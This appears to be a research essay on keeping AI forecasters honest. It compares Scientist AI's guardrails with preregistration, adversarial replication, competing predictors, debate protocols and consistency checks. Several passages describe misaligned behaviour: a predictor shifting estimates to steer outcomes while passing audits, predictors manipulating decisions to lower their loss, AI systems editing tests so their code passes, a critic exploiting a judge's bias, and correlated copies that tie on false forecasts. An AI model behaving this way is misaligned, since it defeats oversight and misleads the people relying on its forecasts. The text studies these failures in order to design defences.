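An interval from 0.25 to 0.98 is of little use to a depositor, and publishing it could start the run. If depositors act on the highest number they hear, the risk rises to 0.98, and the answer still counts as correct because 0.98 is inside the interval. With the narrower interval, the same behaviour would raise the risk only to 0.30.

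The narrower interval has a different weakness because it depends on whether the bank's risk without a forecast is above or below 0.60. The table shows both variants applied to banks that differ in this risk but whose depositors react to forecasts in the same way.

| Risk with no announcement | Narrower interval | Even-handed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.98 |
| 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.30 to 0.98 |
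| 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.98 | 0.30 to 0.98 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.98 | 0.30 to 0.98 |

An increase from 0.59 to 0.61 turns a reassuring answer into an alarming one. Reporting the interval up to the nearest stable answer would not solve this. For the bank at 0.61, the nearest stable answer is 0.30, so the interval would run from 0.30 to 0.61. But a depositor who settled on 0.61 would push the risk above 0.61, outside that interval.

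The last row also shows where Heitzig's rule conflicts with Scientist AI's approach. For that bank, publishing 0.30 would calm depositors and come true, cutting the risk from 0.65 to 0.30. A scaffold that chose the answer with the lowest predicted harm would publish 0.30. Heitzig's rule would not select it, because the rule is meant to remove the discretion to pick an answer for its effects. If the scaffold combined Heitzig's rule with the guardrail, and depositors acted on the highest number, the guardrail would block the interval and the risk would stay at 0.65.

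The choice depends on whether people trust a written definition of harm enough to let a forecaster use it to select the future. Saving a bank is an easy case, but most public forecasts help some people and hurt others, which makes a neutral rule more appealing.

The simple interval formula does not apply in the intensive care unit, because a higher forecast there lowers the risk, but the general procedure still works. The set starts with 90 percent. Announcing 90 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent, and announcing 20 percent raises it back to 90. However the doctors read a set containing both numbers, they either give the extra care or they don't, so no third number can appear. No single number is self-consistent, so the system reports both 20 and 90 percent. Doctors who know why there are two numbers could use that answer well.

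Heitzig's own example of a founder who asks whether her startup will succeed violates the condition on overshooting. Hearing a range unsettles her and pulls her chances toward a neutral value. The smallest set then contains the numbers from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some isolated points above them, which would be hard to explain to her.

The most serious drawback is relying on the predictor's own estimates of how people would react. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, because people can observe only what follows the answer the system announces. If it always announces 0.25 to 0.30 for banks like this one, nobody learns what would follow an announcement of 0.61, and the threshold of 0.60 remains a guess.

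A predictor with a stake in the outcome could exploit this by shifting just one estimate by two points for a bank near the threshold. The fixed rule would turn that small error into a very different announcement, and an auditor checking whether the scaffold followed the rule would find nothing wrong. The rule therefore can't replace training that ignores consequences. Heitzig also relies on such training. The network that estimates reactions must be scored only on accuracy, and it must receive no training signal from the answer the search selects.

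### Gates in AI research pipelines

AI agents now carry out whole studies, from hypothesis to manuscript, and can try far more analyses than a person could. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a typical system does not record the comparisons an agent made and discarded, and preregistration is among the safeguards that current systems most often omit. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for public preregistration of the hypotheses and experiments these agents generate.

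Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, built the commitment into the software. In their system for social science, language models propose questions and interpret results, while fixed code prepares the data and calculates the estimates. A human researcher has to approve the research question and then the method for establishing cause and effect before the software reveals the estimates, and later has to approve publication. Zhu and colleagues call these approval steps "architectural pre-registration".

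An evaluation compared 100 runs of the full system on four datasets with 100 runs of a version that had no gates and let the language model write the code for the data work. Three experts judged the output without knowing which version had produced it, and found critical failures in 16 percent of runs with the full system and 72 percent of runs without its restrictions.

Because the two versions differed in more than the gates, Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that varied the gates and the fixed code separately. The table gives the share of the 20 runs in each cell that had a failure.

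| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data work | 20% | 35% |
| No fixed code for data work | 45% | 70% |

The gates seem to help either way, but the differences are only three runs in the first row and five in the second. The experts' way of counting failures also favours the gates, because a run failed only if a serious defect remained in work that the system had approved or passed on. A researcher could therefore prevent a failure by stopping a bad study. This may explain why 35 percent of runs in the full system fell short on cause and effect but only 16 percent counted as failures.

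Most of the failures were errors such as invented references, questions the data could not answer, and conclusions that did not match the estimates. Gates can catch these simply because a person looks at the work. The experiment did not test whether gates stop someone who wants a particular result, which is what preregistration is for.

The gates can also be skipped. Zhu and colleagues claim only that getting around them takes "affirmative effort". In another project, *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the researchers designed a mechanism to enforce preregistration on their AI agents but never used it, and relied on an agent to keep to the plan.

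### Holding a machine to its plan

Software can still enforce a plan more strictly on a predictor than a registry can on a researcher. A researcher who has filed a plan can look at the data early or run unrecorded analyses. A predictor receives only what its scaffold passes to it, so the scaffold can withhold the results until the plan is final. It can also log every attempt, including failed ones.

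A predictor is also easier to check afterwards than a researcher, who cannot redo her analysis as if she had never seen the data. Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, so its answer should depend only on the question and the trained model. An auditor with a copy of the model could ask the same question again, apply the written rule and see whether it gives the published answer.

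But these measures constrain the software, not the people who write its rules. Developers still choose the prior, the dataset, the definition of harm and the threshold α, and under Heitzig's proposal they choose which kind of set to report. A company could also train ten predictors under ten detailed plans and publish only the plan whose predictor it liked best.

Developers make all these choices again for each new training run, when they already know how the last predictor's forecasts turned out. If a company filed a public plan before every run, outsiders could at least see how many predictors it had trained and discarded, just as trial registries reveal unpublished studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar practice for studies of how AI agents behave.

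## Adversarial replication and competing predictors

Conflict-of-interest rules, blinding and preregistration are meant to keep researchers' stakes in a result from affecting it. Another view is that stakes do little harm if they oppose each other, because someone who gains from exposing an error will look for it. *Adversarial replication* is a safeguard based on this view, in which people who expect or want a different result repeat a study or help design the repeat.

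### Ambition as a safeguard

The philosopher David Hull spent years observing rival schools of biologists who disagreed about how to classify species. In *Science as a Process* (1988), he argued that their ambition helped science. Scientists want credit, and the credit that matters most comes from colleagues who use their work. Anyone who builds on a false result wastes their own time, so scientists have a selfish reason to check the results they use, and a stronger one to check results that threaten their own. Hull thought this explained why scientists treat fabrication, which harms everyone who relies on the result, as worse than plagiarism, which harms the person who deserved the credit.

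In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that ambition also spreads scientists across different methods. Suppose ten chemists want to work out the structure of a molecule. Method A has a 60 percent chance of success however many use it, and method B has a 10 percent chance if one person tries it. Chemists who back the likelier method all choose A. But if each successful method earns a prize that its users share, a chemist using A with the other nine can expect 6 percent of a prize, and the first to switch to B can expect 10 percent. If the methods fail independently, that selfish switch raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 60 to 64 percent.

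Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A second discovery of the same fact adds little benefit for society, so the custom gives scientists credit roughly in proportion to what their work contributes. He argued that the custom divides scientists' labour better than rewarding every success would.

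Merton also relied on competition, but mainly to control scientists' motives, whereas these philosophers treat the motives as useful in themselves. Their arguments hold only if rivals benefit from each other's mistakes and the reward goes to whoever is right. If a whole field gains from the same kind of result, nobody has much reason to look for errors in it.

### How often findings survive a repeat

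Large replication projects give some idea of how well ordinary rivalry works. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the repeats did, and their average effect was about half as large. The New York Times (2026) gives the success rate as 39 percent, the share of repeats that the teams themselves judged to match the original.

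Some replications differed considerably from the original studies. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in *Science* in 2016 that one original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. They also found that replications succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and about 15 percent of the time when they had not. That could mean the unendorsed plans didn't reproduce the original studies well, or that authors were more willing to endorse replications of findings they trusted.

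The newest large programme, SCORE, involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). One of its papers, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers checked the replication plans in advance, and the teams reused the original materials where they could. A typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The replications gave a significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55 percent.

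*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that the typical effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Some decline was likely anyway, because the programme repeated only positive results, which tend to be overestimates. The success rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen measures of success.

Even the higher of these figures means that ordinary competition had left many weak claims unrefuted for years. Hull's mechanism works when somebody needs a result or feels threatened by it, and many published claims probably meet neither condition. Organised replication can test those claims, but the people who do it may not oppose them, and the original researchers can still say afterwards that the repeat was unfair.

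### A test designed by both sides

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents agree on the test before anyone runs it, which makes that complaint harder to sustain. The Cogitate Consortium compared two theories of consciousness this way. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with help from the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. *Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find it mainly toward the back of the brain.

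Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support its rival, integrated information theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes how both camps and neutral researchers agreed in advance on what would count as a pass or a failure. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible.

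The consortium ran the experiments on 256 people. According to *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*, independent laboratories collected the data with three kinds of brain measurement, each on separate participants. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when images appeared but showed no second burst when they vanished, even though other areas responded clearly at that moment. The synchronisation at the back of the brain did not last. Each theory therefore failed a central test that its own supporters had accepted.

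Neither camp gave up its theory. Dehaene, Tononi and Koch co-authored the 2025 paper, which declared no winner, and workspace supporters published their own reading of the data. After the first results became public in 2023, *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* judged that integrated information theory had not won but that workspace theory had done worse. Later that year, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Supporters of both theories have since agreed on another round of tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to run it on monkeys and mice.

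The agreement made it hard for either side to deny that a prediction had failed, but it did not settle how much the failure should count against the theory. Scientists who have built their careers on a theory can always blame a secondary assumption instead. Developers have more power over a predictor than the agreement had over the scientists, because they can write the predictor's entire reward.

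### Two predictors and one decision

Hudson uses that power to make predictors compete with each other. The scheme is for people who use a predictor to help them make a choice. In the intensive care unit discussed earlier, doctors could ask for two forecasts for each patient, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it, and choose the option with the lower predicted risk. The true risks are 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without it.

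A single predictor gains by misleading the doctors. With π as the true chance of the event and p as the forecast, its expected squared-error loss is again

(p − π)² + π(1 − π).

The second term is 0.16 with extra care and 0.09 without it, because the outcome is easier to predict when a patient will almost certainly die. An honest predictor gets the patient treated and has the larger expected loss. A predictor that falsely reports a 95 percent risk of death with care, and 90 percent without it, gets the treatment withheld and has the smaller expected loss. Nobody discovers that the 95 percent forecast was false, because the patient never receives the care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem has no general solution with one predictor, unless the scoring rule favours some outcomes over others.

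Hudson's solution is to ask two predictors and score each on the difference between its loss and the other's. If their forecasts for the chosen option are p₁ and p₂, the first predictor's expected result is

[(p₁ − π)² + π(1 − π)] − [(p₂ − π)² + π(1 − π)] = (p₁ − π)² − (p₂ − π)².

The term π(1 − π) cancels. Steering the doctors toward the easier case still lowers a predictor's loss, but it lowers the rival's loss by the same amount, so steering gives no advantage.

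When the predictors disagree, the doctors in Hudson's main version use the more favourable forecast for each option. If one predictor reports a 95 percent risk with care and the other reports 20, the doctors use the 20 and give the care. The first predictor then loses by (0.95 − 0.20)², or 0.56. A predictor that is too optimistic also loses. If it reports a 10 percent risk without care, its forecast is tested and it loses by 0.64. If both predictors report 95 percent with care, they tie, but either could win by 0.56 by reporting the true risk instead.

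### Hudson's theorem and experiments

The theorem covers two or more predictors that all know the true chances. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own. Hudson proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium under this scheme, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses their preferred option and receives an accurate forecast for it. A further theorem shows that only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes. Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

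The guarantee is weaker for options that nobody takes, since forecasts about them can't be checked against outcomes. A decision maker who sometimes picks at random among acceptable options can restore the incentive for those options without ever taking a disastrous one.

The options also have to be described in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks a predictor which restaurant to choose but not which dish. The predictor could forecast a disappointing meal, and the diner would then order something cheap and be disappointed. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that a search that halves the list at each step needs few comparisons.

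Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that advised a simulated decision maker with eight options and eight possible outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded networks for influencing the choice. Networks scored alone became accurate about the option the decision maker took but much less accurate about the options as a whole, and the decision maker's results soon stopped improving. Competing networks improved on both kinds of accuracy, and the decision maker's results kept improving.

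Another experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network removed more of the manipulation than ending the reward for influence did. Competition between exact copies worked about as well as ending the reward. Slightly different versions seemed to do better than exact copies, but the difference could be due to chance. Hudson suspects small disagreements give the more accurate version an incentive to get its preferred option chosen. The experiments used toy environments, and nobody has yet shown the same effect in a large model that forecasts real events.

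The scheme also conflicts with the plan for Scientist AI because it rewards predictors for accuracy after people have acted on their answers. Bengio and colleagues forbid such rewards even when the incentives look harmless.

### When the forecast itself moves the event

The cancellation works because both predictors face the same π and neither forecast changes it once the doctors have chosen. A public forecast about a bank breaks this condition. Suppose two predictors publicly forecast the same bank's failure. If both say 0.30, the risk is 0.30 and they tie. If one instead says 0.98, depositors who hear both numbers become frightened enough to raise the risk to 0.70.

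The π(1 − π) term still cancels. The remaining loss is (0.30 − 0.70)² = 0.16 for the honest rival and (0.98 − 0.70)² ≈ 0.078 for the deviator. The deviator wins even though its forecast was badly wrong before it was issued and is still 28 percentage points too high.

The difference between the two losses equals (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂ − 2π), so the predictor whose forecast is closer to the true risk wins. The midpoint between these two forecasts is 0.64.

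| Risk after both forecasts | Loss at 0.30 | Loss at 0.98 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Tie |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The predictors thus compete to influence depositors more. If both already predict 0.98 and one alone returns to 0.30, the risk falls only to 0.70 and that predictor loses. The zero-sum rule would then keep the bank run going.

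The scheme can work for the bank if the predictors' forecasts stay private and the scaffold treats each possible announcement as an option. The scaffold would query both predictors for the probability of failure if it publishes 0.30, if it publishes 0.98 and if it publishes nothing. Depositors would hear only the announcement, so the private forecasts could not change the risk that follows it, and the shared term would cancel as it does for the doctors. The scaffold would still need a rule for choosing among announcements.

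### Arguments before a limited judge

Joint scoring needs an outcome, but people often can't easily check one, for example when they have to decide whether a large program written by an AI system is safe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that AI systems often cheat when their training environment has a flaw, for instance by editing the tests so that their code always passes.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than to attack, because the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can understand. The judge has to be disinterested, but the debaters don't, and their training rewards them for winning.

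Scientist AI also separates arguing from judging. Fornasiere and colleagues plan a generator that proposes hypotheses and explanations, and they accept that some of these may be misleading or self-serving. The generator can do nothing without the approval of the predictor, which they call the estimator. They compare this to the theory of proof systems, where a limited but trusted verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful but untrusted source. Unlike the judge in ordinary debate, which is weaker than the debaters but already exists, the estimator still has to be built. The arrangement is only as neutral as the training that produces the estimator.

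### Provers and estimators

A dishonest debater can sometimes win by making the argument too complicated to check. It splits a claim into many steps and hides one flaw where neither side can find it. The opponent knows that something is wrong but can't point to it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol to prevent this:

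1. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones.
2. The *estimator* gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until a person can judge what remains.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a flaw could be in any of them. The estimator might give each step a 99 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any single estimate is wrong, and the argument fails.

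The same arithmetic can defeat a true argument. If every step is sound but the estimator assigns each one 99 percent, the prover can correct any one estimate by only a single point. At 99.9 percent per step, the total would have been about 90 percent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument, whose conclusion does not depend on such small differences. They proved that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has, even when the argument is unstable. A true claim that has only unstable arguments will lose, which they regard as the safer kind of error.

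The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. A proof that honest play can win does not guarantee that training will produce honest players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes this objection to the whole field and argues that research should focus on what models will learn, not only on which answers a judge could verify in principle.

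### Recent results on debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges choosing between two answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which still left them wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Hearing a single AI advocate did not help.

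Results for AI judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though this decline could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges did not help significantly. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority changed their minds more often than those in an incorrect minority.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They tested debates about code and logic puzzles with five pairs of models. Debate helped the judge in the three pairs where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Nearly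 all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, not from later rounds of argument.

Debate outcomes matter more when they are used for training, because they then change how the debaters behave. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap.

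But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, and they think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Setting two interested parties against each other therefore protects the judge only until one of them finds an easier way to win than being right.

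### Checking a predictor against itself

A forecaster can also be tested with less effort, and without an opponent, by checking whether its forecasts contradict each other. If it gives each of two candidates a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong, and this is clear before the result is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into ten tests and measures each inconsistency by the profit a bettor could make from it whatever the outcome.

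Models that did better on these tests also tended to forecast better. The link was strongest for a test of conditional probability, which checks whether the chance of P times the chance of Q given P equals the chance of both. Its correlation with forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes several tests perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass a test, the forecasts became more consistent on that test but not reliably more accurate.

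*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already handled simple structures such as mutually exclusive events. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used a harder test modelled on Scientist AI, whose training is meant to penalise inconsistencies about unobserved causes. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly, then the probability of each possible hidden cause and of the event given each cause. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate differed from the one calculated from the causes by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points respectively. Within each of the seven models, larger inconsistencies were associated with larger errors.

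In principle, such a check could expose a predictor with a stake. The previous section described a predictor that shifts a single estimate by two points to push a bank across the threshold at 0.60. Suppose it puts the chance of an interest-rate rise at 30 percent, and the bank's risk at 0.80 with a rise and 0.50 without one. Together these answers imply a risk of

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59.

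If the predictor gives 0.61 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. But a gap of two points is about as large as the ordinary inconsistency that Potash found in the best models, so an auditor could not distinguish it from noise in a single case. A pattern across many banks would be easier to detect.

A predictor could also avoid detection by shifting all of its related answers together. The studies surveyed in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found that training can make models more coherent, and a more coherent predictor would leave fewer contradictions for an auditor to find. A forecast of 0.98 passes every consistency test if the predictor also gives survival a probability of 0.02 and keeps its other answers consistent with these.

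### Copies that err together

All these methods assume that when one party is wrong, another is likely to notice. This assumption can fail without the laboratories knowing it. For years, cancer researchers used a cell line called MDA-MB-435 to study breast cancer, until genetic comparisons matched it to a melanoma, a form of skin cancer. Two laboratories using the same cells could have repeated each other's experiments perfectly and still been wrong about which disease they were studying. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes a similar danger in consciousness research and argues that the Cogitate results reveal more about the field's measurements than about the two theories.

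Language models from different developers can make the same mistakes because they are similar networks trained on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that were both wrong on legal questions gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of them.

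Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel contains. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 judges. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that above 2.6. On the main task, the panel was right 72 percent of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 percent. Shared difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of the gap.

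Forecasts are harder to assess. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models are old. The figure also overstates their shared mistakes, because Spiro measures error as the distance between forecast and outcome. When an event with a 30 percent chance happens, forecasters who all correctly gave it 30 percent are counted as making the same error.

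Other work avoids part of this problem by testing which forecasts make a combined forecast more accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, searched for the best mix of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out reduced the mix's accuracy most because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise found that a program trained to combine forecasts gave more weight to models with unusual errors than to models that were accurate on their own.

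Choosing models from different companies may do little to stop them from making the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs drawn from 15 models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

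How often two models make the same error depends on each model's error rate as well as on how correlated their errors are. Two models that each accept 20 percent of false claims would both accept 4 percent of them if their errors were independent, 7.2 percent if the errors had a correlation of 0.2, and 8.8 percent if the correlation were 0.3.

Consistency checks miss many of these shared errors. If two models both label "61 is larger than 72" true and "61 is smaller than 72" false, each is consistent and they agree. Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions exposed from 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both models labeled true in their written answers.

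Joint scoring has the same blind spot. If two predictors both assign a probability of 0.30 to an event whose true chance is 0.60, the difference between their losses is zero. During training, either could beat the other by moving toward 0.60, but if they are copies with the same data, whatever keeps one at 0.30 also keeps the other there. If both had acquired the same goal and prioritized it over their scores, they could make the same false forecast and still tie.

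Two Scientist AI predictors with the same prior and data are supposed to approach the same Bayesian posterior, so their agreement would suggest that training had worked but wouldn't show that the prior or the data were sound. Retraining from new random weights would vary only the starting point. A more useful competing predictor would come from a team that chose its own data and prior and stood to gain from finding the first team's predictor wrong.

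## Whether a predictor should be indifferent to consequences

Many philosophers of science reject the assumption behind the safeguards described so far, that a good answer doesn't depend on its consequences. They argue that scientists reason badly when they ignore the consequences of being wrong. If so, a predictor that is indifferent to consequences might reason badly too.

### Rudner's argument

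The best-known version of the argument is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner looked for a value judgement within the scientific method itself because he found earlier arguments for values in science too weak. Those arguments were that scientists need values to choose their research problems, and that they have ordinary human prejudices. Opponents could reply that the choice of problem comes before the science, and that a good scientist resists prejudice.

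Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The same applies to significance levels in statistics, where the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive is only a convention.

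Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term *inductive risk* for the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's premise. If accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences, he argued, scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

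In Jeffrey's example, a physician wants to give children a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus, and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict suits both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would needlessly deny the vaccine to the monkeys. A scientist who reports only the probability avoids the conflict, because the physician and the veterinarian can each combine it with their own view of how bad a mistake would be.

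Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2 percent, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses, but he counted this among the weightiest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability.

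Rudner's objection is strongest when applied to the decision to stop working on an estimate. Suppose a scientist arrives at an estimate of 2 percent after a month of work, and another month might change it to 3 percent. By stopping, she decides that 2 percent is good enough for the people who will rely on it. She could also estimate how uncertain the figure is, but she would have to decide when to stop working on that estimate too. Heather Douglas likewise argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that estimating uncertainty moves the value judgement back a level without removing it.

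Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns how advisers have to communicate. If an adviser must call a risk either "likely" or "unlikely" and its probability is near the boundary, she has to consider which mistake would be worse. A predictor that reports numbers avoids this problem, but software that turns those numbers into warnings still faces it.

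### The same slides, read three times

Jeffrey's solution also assumes that the evidence is already settled when the scientist calculates the probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that value judgements arise earlier. Her main example is a study published in 1978 by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats the pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. The results became central to US regulation of dioxin.

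A pathologist reread the slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The original reading and the two later ones gave different numbers of tumours. The seven pathologists disagreed among themselves and resorted to voting. Maine used the 1990 reading to weaken its water-quality standards.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry will pay for unnecessary rules. Either policy changes the data before anyone calculates a probability, so someone who receives only the final probability can't correct for it.

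Douglas supports blinding to stop pathologists from seeing what they want to see, but it could not fully work here. At the two higher doses, the rats' livers showed other damage that revealed which group each rat belonged to, and most of the doubtful slides came from those groups.

Even if everyone had agreed on the slides, scientists would still have had to choose a model to interpret them. In one model, dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while in another, any dose can cause cancer, though smaller doses are less likely to. The study had about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, so it could not show which model was right. Larger studies would help, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

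Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of error throughout their work, but she doesn't think values can replace evidence. *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that she distinguishes two roles for values in her 2009 book. In a *direct* role, a value is itself a reason for a decision. In an *indirect* role, it helps someone decide how to handle uncertain evidence. Values may play a direct role in choosing what to study, but only an indirect role in choosing between hypotheses.

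### A probability from the predictor, a threshold from people

Scientist AI uses Jeffrey's division of labour. The predictor estimates the probability of a harm, while people define the harm and decide how much risk to accept. The guardrail compares the estimate with the threshold they set. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail is sensitive to consequences, even though the predictor is trained without regard to them.

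In a simplified example of this division, an AI agent proposes an action, and the predictor estimates a 2 percent risk that the action will cause a certain harm. Blocking the action removes the risk but causes a loss of 1 unit, perhaps because it delays a project. Blocking is worthwhile if the risk multiplied by the loss from the harm is more than 1, so the break-even risk is 1 divided by the loss from the harm.

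| Cost of the harm | Expected cost of going ahead | Cost of blocking | Break-even risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1% | Block |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1 | 5% | Go ahead |

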